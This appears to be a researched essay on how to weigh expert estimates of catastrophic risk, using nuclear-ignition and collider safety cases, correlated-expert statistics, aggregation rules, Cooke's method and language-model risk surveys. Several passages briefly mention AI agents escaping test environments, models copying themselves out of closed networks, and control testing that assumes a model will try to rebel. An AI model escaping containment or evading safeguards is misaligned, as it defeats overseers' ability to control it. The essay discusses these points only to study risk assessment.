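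The same selection problem makes one engineer's fear weak evidence when the field is large. It also weakens the argument of anyone who cites Duesberg or Pauling to dismiss a dissenter, because those two men's failures are famous too.

Neither side in the argument about AI can easily compare itself to Wegener. Hinton was in a similar position when most of his colleagues thought neural networks were nonsense. But AI researchers are divided about the risk of catastrophe, so neither he nor LeCun is contradicting a consensus on it.

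### Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who helped run the bomb project, took the possibility seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take such a chance.

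Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against it in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusion provides the gains, and most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes without heating anything nearby.

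When the three physicists didn't know a number, they chose the most dangerous value they could justify. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch, and that all the energy stays where the reaction releases it. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a million kilograms of fission fuel, even at perfect efficiency, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light.

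Teller wanted to build much bigger bombs, so he was not neutral, but another physicist could check his calculation without trusting him, though at the time only if they had a security clearance. Physicists with clearance had done the main calculations before the first test in 1945, but the report stayed secret until the 1970s, so everyone else had to trust them. Since the first test, governments have set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

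Compton apparently also put the chance of catastrophe at slightly less than three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 magazine interview that this was the calculated chance, and that he would have stopped the work if it had been more than three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. A reader in 1959 who trusted the Nobel laureate's number would have judged the danger much less accurately than one who understood the argument about nitrogen.

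### Whether a collider could make a dangerous black hole

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before the physics laboratory CERN switched it on in 2008, some people feared it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth.

CERN's main answer was that collisions like the LHC's had long been happening in nature without destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC's collisions have. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used measurements to estimate that about 250,000 such hits occur on the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10^22 since the planet formed. They expected the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 10^17 collisions each. The Earth has therefore survived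 the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has survived about a billion.

The argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving extremely fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They explained why such a black hole should evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, and then considered what would happen if it did not. The Earth or the Sun would stop an electrically charged black hole even if a cosmic ray had made it, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows that charged ones are harmless.

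That left stable black holes with no charge, which might get through the Sun as well. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. The LHC could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger than usual over very short distances. The two physicists worked out what would happen for different values of that distance:

- If gravity is unusually strong only below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it did any noticeable harm.
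- If gravity is unusually strong at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies whatever the distance is. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

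Four of the five physicists who wrote the official review worked at CERN, and they stated its conclusion more strongly than the evidence required. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the attempts to stop the LHC in court, contrasts their phrase "no conceivable danger" with Giddings and Mangano's admission that the Earth might not trap these black holes in every scenario. Mangano also co-wrote the review. An outsider had good reason to discount CERN's assurances about its own machine, but not the evidence from the age of white dwarfs, which CERN could not influence. Other physicists can also reuse the method, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

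### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Even a very good argument may contain a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Nobody can be that sure of not having made an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation like this gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

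P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the roughly one in a billion chance from the case where the argument is sound. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the report claims, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

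The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

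Safety arguments for colliders have also needed correction. An earlier American machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied too simply on the Earth's survival, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Kent found a worse error in the first version of a safety paper for the same machine, which described a limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The researchers removed the remark after he objected. Their expertise in particle collisions hadn't taught them how much risk the public should accept.

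Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the danger of a mistake. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering three: that the black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep their charge and get stuck in the Earth or Sun, and that the existence of old stars rules out the rest. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real protection is smaller.

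The formula's result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate, so the formula doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and if that chance is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, a flaw in the argument hardly matters. Ord and colleagues wanted more work on these numbers before anyone treated the safety review as conclusive, but CERN went ahead without it.

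### What AI research has instead

No accepted theory gives the probability that advanced AI will escape human control. The physicists knew they had to compare energy gained with energy lost, and they knew the laws governing both, but nobody knows which quantities to compare for AI. There is no natural evidence to rely on either, since astronomers know of no old planets that have survived superintelligence.

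The lesson of *Probing the Improbable* still applies to very low estimates. If there is a 20 percent chance that the reasons for Ball's figure of 0.01 percent are flawed, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if they are, the total is about 1 percent, a hundred times his figure. The same doubt lowers very high estimates. Under the same two assumptions, a 99 percent chance of catastrophe falls to about 80 percent, while Hinton's 10 percent falls only to 9. All these adjustments use guesses, so they can expose overconfidence but can't establish the true risk.

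*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI is less of a special case than it seems. Engineers including Roger Boisjoly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986, and they had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to get rough probabilities from experts' judgment because a decision can't wait. But the *Challenger* engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, including a cold one, and they knew the morning of the launch would be even colder. AI researchers can point to agents that escaped from a test environment, but the step from there to extinction is much larger than the step from a damaged seal to a failed one.

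AI developers have some partial substitutes for a calculation. They can test whether a model can do something that a catastrophe would require, such as copying itself out of a closed network. If it fails even when skilled people help it, that model probably can't cause a catastrophe that way. But such tests can miss things, and the result provides little evidence about the next model. By contrast, the argument about nitrogen covered bombs far larger than any that existed in 1946.

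Developers can also assume the worst, as the physicists did. They can assume that a model will try to rebel and test whether the safeguards stop it, rather than estimate how likely it is to try. This avoids one of the hardest questions in the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, but it works only if the testers playing the rebellious model are at least as resourceful as the model itself.

Another way to test a theory of rare disasters, Ord and colleagues suggest, is to see whether it correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. For AI, these would include agents escaping from test environments.

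Ord and colleagues also recommend having two teams study the same risk, one trying to assess it objectively and the other trying to show that the danger is real. The teams would repeatedly criticise each other's work. AI companies could do this before releasing a model and publish both teams' arguments. Outsiders would then know which objections the company had failed to answer, though they would still lack an estimate of the probability of extinction.

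## How to combine a survey with individual statements

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 1,489 answers about the risk of extinction or disempowerment averaged about 18 percent. An outsider who has adopted that average then hears another expert, as well informed as the respondents, put the risk at 50 percent. If she counts every answer equally, his is one of 1,490 and raises her average by 0.02 percentage points. If the respondents share mistakes that he doesn't make, she should move her estimate much further toward his.

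### What a thousand opinions are worth

A larger survey won't correct an error that AI researchers have picked up from the papers they all read. Similarly, if a thousand people measure a table with copies of a faulty ruler, their careless readings will cancel out, but the ruler's error will remain.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a group loses when its members' errors are related, and found that the limits on its precision "tend to be remarkably low". In the simplest case, *n* experts are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. The effective number of experts, meaning how many fully independent opinions the group is worth, is then

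*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from comparing two averages. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* experts whose errors have pairwise correlation *r* has error variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent experts has error variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

With 1,489 answers and an assumed *r* of 0.2, the survey is worth 1,489/298.6, or about five independent experts. Other values of *r* give very different results:

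| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,489 | 1,489 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so at 0.2 a survey of a million researchers would still be worth only five.

If the outsider treats the survey as five experts at 18 percent and the newcomer as a sixth at 50 percent, her new average is 140/6, or about 23 percent, a rise of about 5 points instead of 0.02. But this assumes that his errors are uncorrelated with the respondents' errors. If they have the same correlation of 0.2 with each respondent's errors, he is just the 1,490th respondent, and her average should rise by only 0.02 points. With a correlation of 0.1, the best weight for his opinion is about a tenth, and her average should rise by about 3 points. His weight therefore depends heavily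 on whether he formed his opinion in a different way from the respondents.

For the same reason, the most useful person to add to a group may not be the one with the best individual record. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that it can be better to add experts who lower the group's average correlation. Surveying another 1,489 machine learning authors would raise the effective number by less than 0.01. Adding five security engineers would raise it by about 2.8 if their errors had a correlation of 0.2 with one another and were unrelated to the authors' errors. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) recommends either training experts to form relatively independent opinions or allowing for the dependence when combining their opinions.

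All of this concerns how strong the survey is as evidence about the risk. Someone who only wants to know what AI researchers believe can count the 1,489 answers as 1,489 pieces of evidence, though non-response is still a problem.

### How to find out the correlation

Nobody has measured *r* for estimates of AI risk, so 0.2 is only an assumption. Broomell and Budescu list studies in which the correlation between experts' forecasts ranged from 0.60, for managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, to 0.97, for sports forecasters. Those figures are too high to use for *r*, because two good forecasters will also agree when both are right.

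Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) avoids this problem by using questions whose answers became known. For each question, he looked at where the true value fell within each expert's range, which shows whether experts tended to miss in the same direction. Across 40 panels with 698 experts, the average correlation between experts' errors was 0.39. At that value, the AI Impacts survey would be worth fewer than three independent experts.

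AI Impacts could do something similar with its respondents' old forecasts, such as those about the Putnam competition and folding laundry. But even if respondents' errors were correlated on those questions, their errors about extinction may not be.

The spread of the answers isn't enough to determine *r*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the answers of 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. That measures how much the answers differ from one another, but *r* also depends on how far they are all wrong in the same direction. If *r* is 0.05, the average of such answers will typically be off by about 5 points. If it is 0.2, the typical error is between 11 and 12 points, and at 0.5 it is 23. Choosing a value of *r* therefore means guessing how wrong the whole field could be.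 Assuming no correlation gives a typical error of 0.6 points, which is far too precise to believe for a question like this.

A low correlation between experts' answers doesn't prove that they think independently either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert weighs several pieces of evidence and then adds random error. If two experts use the same evidence and weigh it identically, the correlation between their answers is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the variance of the random error divided by the variance of the judgment they share. When *d* is 4, the correlation is 0.2. So a field could have the correlation assumed here even if everyone in it had read the same arguments, weighed them identically and then made large random errors.

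### Means, medians and odds

Even with four independent and equally good experts, the result depends on how one combines their answers. The table shows three common rules applied to estimates of 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent, and then to the same estimates with the 1 replaced by a zero:

| Rule | 1, 5, 10 and 50% | 0, 5, 10 and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.5% | 16.25% |
| Median | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.1% | 0% |

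Under the last rule, the four probabilities are first converted to odds of 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/16,929, and the fourth root of that gives odds of about 0.088, or a probability of about 8 percent.

The mean is the right rule if the outsider thinks one of the four experts has the correct probability but has no idea which one. The median is safer when some answers may be careless or dishonest.

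A more technical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that the outsider gets the same result whether she updates the experts' estimates on new evidence before or after combining them. If all four experts learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, she gets 21 percent either way. With the ordinary mean, she gets 29 percent if she updates first and 37 percent if she combines first.

The disadvantage is that one person who answers exactly zero forces the result to zero, even if a thousand others say 50 percent. An answer of 100 percent likewise forces it to 100. If a survey contains both, as the AI Impacts surveys do, the result is undefined. Analysts usually replace a zero with some small number, but the respondent probably hasn't thought about which small number he means, and the choice affects the result. In the example, replacing the zero with 0.1 percent gives a combined estimate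 of 4.7 percent, and replacing it with one in a million gives 0.9 percent.

These differences can change what a government should do. In one of the earlier examples, a long halt was worthwhile only if the risk was above 12.5 percent. The mean of the four estimates would justify that halt, but the other two rules would not. Anyone who reports a combined figure should name the rule they used and give the results of the others. For AI risk, I would use the median to summarize a survey, because it still works when people answer 0 or 100, and publish the full spread of answers beside it.

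### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that avoids treating all experts as equally good. Panels that use it average 11 experts. Besides the questions that nobody can answer yet, the experts answer about 14 test questions from their field whose answers are known or soon will be. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 5 percent chance that it is above the high value, and an equal chance that it is above or below the middle value.

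If an expert judges her uncertainty correctly, then out of 20 test questions, about one answer should fall below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. If eight answers fall outside it, she is overconfident, since the chance of so many misses from someone who judged her uncertainty correctly is well under 1 percent. Cooke's method gives experts like her little weight and relies more on those whose ranges fit the results.

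Weighting experts by their test results seems to work. In 49 panels since 2006, Cooke reports, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 times the true value when every expert had the same weight, and by 2.2 times when the weights depended on the tests. Averaging everyone's middle values missed by about 1,470 times, but a few huge errors can produce a figure like that, so it exaggerates how bad a typical average is. Cooke advises looking for "better experts not bigger crowds". He is assessing his own method, but he has tested it against real outcomes, which nobody has done for methods of combining estimates of AI risk.

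Cooke also found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions tended to be the better ones in accurate panels and the worse ones in inaccurate panels. An outsider who doesn't yet know whether a panel is accurate therefore can't tell whether the experts who agree are its better or worse ones.

Test questions for AI risk are hard to write because they should require the same skill as the real question, and no question about human extinction has a known answer. Questions about benchmarks have answers, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-run questions and long-run estimates of the risk. AI risk also spans several fields, so the same expert might deserve a high weight on what models can do and a low weight on how governments will respond.

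Researchers could still use Cooke's method for parts of the problem. They could ask experts for ranges on how many AI agents will escape from test environments next year, how long the companies will take to notice and how much damage the agents will do. Constantin reports that the letter Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed in October 2026 asks for an international body to record when containment fails. Such a body would give researchers an agreed record against which to check every expert's ranges.

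### Hinton's two estimates

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50 percent. He added that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10 to 20 percent is a plausible figure once he takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

The higher figure is Hinton's independent impression, which is what he believes for his own reasons before adjusting for what others think. The lower one is his all-things-considered view, which includes that adjustment. He can honestly report both. Someone deciding how to act should use her all-things-considered view, since her colleagues may know something she doesn't. But combining the opinions of many experts requires their independent impressions, because their all-things-considered views already include other people's opinions, some of which would be counted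 twice.

In an invented example, one of ten experts has an independent impression of 50 percent and the other nine have 5 percent, so the average is 9.5 percent. If only the worried expert adjusts for what the others think, and publishes 15 percent, the average of the published figures is 6 percent. This average counts the nine experts' views twice, once in their own answers and again in his. If the nine had instead moved up to 10 percent while he stayed at 50, the average would have been 14 percent. Averaging published figures therefore gives more weight to experts who refuse to adjust than to those who are willing to.

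If all ten experts moved their answers halfway toward the average, the average would stay at 9.5 percent, but the answers would be half as far apart. A reader who saw only the adjusted figures would think the experts agreed much more than their own reasons justified.

An outsider who averages Hinton's 10 to 20 percent with a survey of AI researchers may count some opinions twice, because Hinton adjusted his estimate for other people's views and some of those people may have answered the survey. Some respondents may also have adjusted their answers because of Hinton. AI Impacts asks "What probability do you put on" the outcome, which could mean either what respondents think from their own reasons or what they believe after considering everyone else's views. It could ask for both, in that order.

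Yudkowsky and Soares quote only the first half of Hinton's remark, the 50 percent, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They accurately label it as his personal estimate, but the page doesn't mention that he believes the risk is lower after considering other opinions. People who quote only the 10 to 20 percent leave out just as much. The 50 percent is also more than two years old, and Hinton said in August 2026 that he had become a little less scared, so it may no longer be his impression.

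Shared evidence leads to double counting even when nobody adjusts their opinion toward anyone else's. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how to combine the opinions of experts who rely partly on the same information. Suppose two researchers have both read a study that supports a claim with a likelihood ratio of 3, and each has also seen a private result with a ratio of 2. Each reports a combined ratio of 6. An outsider who gives the claim a 5 percent probability and multiplies the two sixes reaches 65 percent. The study should count only once, so the correct product is 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, which takes her to 39 percent. To learn that both researchers relied on the same study, she has to ask what their opinions are based on.

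### Employers, pay and shares

Colleagues at one company see the same internal results, hear from the same executives and often own shares in it. The insiders in Palisade's videos had worked at only three companies, so their opinions may count for much less than twelve independent ones.

Financial interests differ from shared reading because an outsider sometimes knows which way they bias experts' answers. She can use the formula for the effective number to calculate how uncertain an average is when shared errors could go in either direction. If she knows that a group's answers are too low, she should also raise the estimate itself.

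It is unclear which way financial interest biases what AI companies and their employees say about risk. An employee with shares loses money if a government slows development, which is a reason to call AI safe. But if Burry is right that talk of doom raises valuations, the same shares are a reason to call AI dangerous. Hinton told NDTV that the companies say they want regulation but mostly oppose specific proposals. If he is right, their general warnings commit them to little, and their position on a specific bill is better evidence of what they want.

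Huang's interest in selling chips gives him a reason to play down AI risk. Safety nonprofits have the opposite incentive, because donors who stop worrying about AI may stop giving. People who own no shares can still have a career at stake. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced the risks. That is a good reason to stay, but it adds to the self-selection among safety researchers, because those who stop believing in the danger are likely to leave.

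Researchers could estimate how much such interests matter by asking survey respondents whether they own shares in AI companies and reporting shareholders' answers separately. The closest evidence so far is Field's small survey, where academics' and industry researchers' ratings of statements about catastrophic risk differed by no more than about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This gives no sign of a large bias from working in industry, though Field didn't measure shareholdings.

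### Counting signatures but not refusals

The number of signatures on an open letter is weak evidence of how widely a field agrees with it unless the number of refusals is also known. Four hundred signatures would be 80 percent of the scientists approached if the organisers had written to 500, but 2 percent if they had written to 20,000, which is roughly how many people AI Impacts invited to its survey. Eighty percent would be close to a consensus, whereas 2 percent could sign even if nearly everyone in the field disagreed with the letter.

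People also decline for reasons unrelated to the claim. Some dislike the policy a letter asks for, some can't sign without their employer's permission, and some never open the email. A list of refusals would be hard to interpret. Organisers could at least publish how many people they approached and ask those who declined for a reason, as AI Impacts did for its survey in 2024.

Organisers also word letters so that many people can sign them. The 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence that calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability of extinction. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

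*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* shows how widely estimates of the risk varied among people who signed the statement. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said in 2011 that the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Paul Christiano gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46 percent chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in that time. Everyone quoted on the page had signed the statement, so averaging their estimates would show only what a selected group of worried people thinks.

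The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers take extinction seriously, but not for any particular probability.

More than 1,300 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They know the competitive pressure it describes, but only a few people wrote it. If the writers described the problem badly, the other signatures don't correct the mistake, although 1,300 separate accounts might have.

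Adding up the signatures on different letters would also be a mistake, because it would count some people more than once. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement, the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 and the scientists' letter in October 2026.

### Two hundred and forty-one language models

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put AI Impacts' general question about extinction, word for word, to language models from 33 developers. He collected five answers from each model at each of its settings. The median estimate across the 241 models he analysed was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models' estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

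If the models were treated as independent experts, their average would have a typical error of only 0.3 percentage points. But their training texts overlap heavily and probably include articles about the AI Impacts surveys and Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or the like in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk writes that the answers "are not independent judgments" and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

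With an assumed correlation of 0.9, the 241 models would count as much as 1.1 independent experts. The close agreement makes a high correlation plausible. If the true risk were 0.1 percent or 60 percent, nearly all the models would be wrong in the same direction. Newer models agree more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released since 5 March 2026 and 5.5 for earlier ones. The newer models may be better at judging the risk, but they may also have been trained on more of the same articles.

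Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13 percent at the most expensive. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The more expensive models may assess the danger better, but they may also have had different training texts or instructions about how to discuss AI. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave.

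Researchers could test whether the models merely repeat what people have written by training one without any published estimates of the risk and then asking it the question. If it still gave 10 percent, it would at least not be copying someone else's number. But it would have learned from the same arguments as the researchers, so it might share many of their errors.

The models' 10 percent should not count as a second source alongside a survey, because an outsider who asks a chatbot to check a survey's figure may just get the survey's own result back. This problem will grow if survey respondents start asking chatbots before they answer, because the next models will learn from articles that report those answers.
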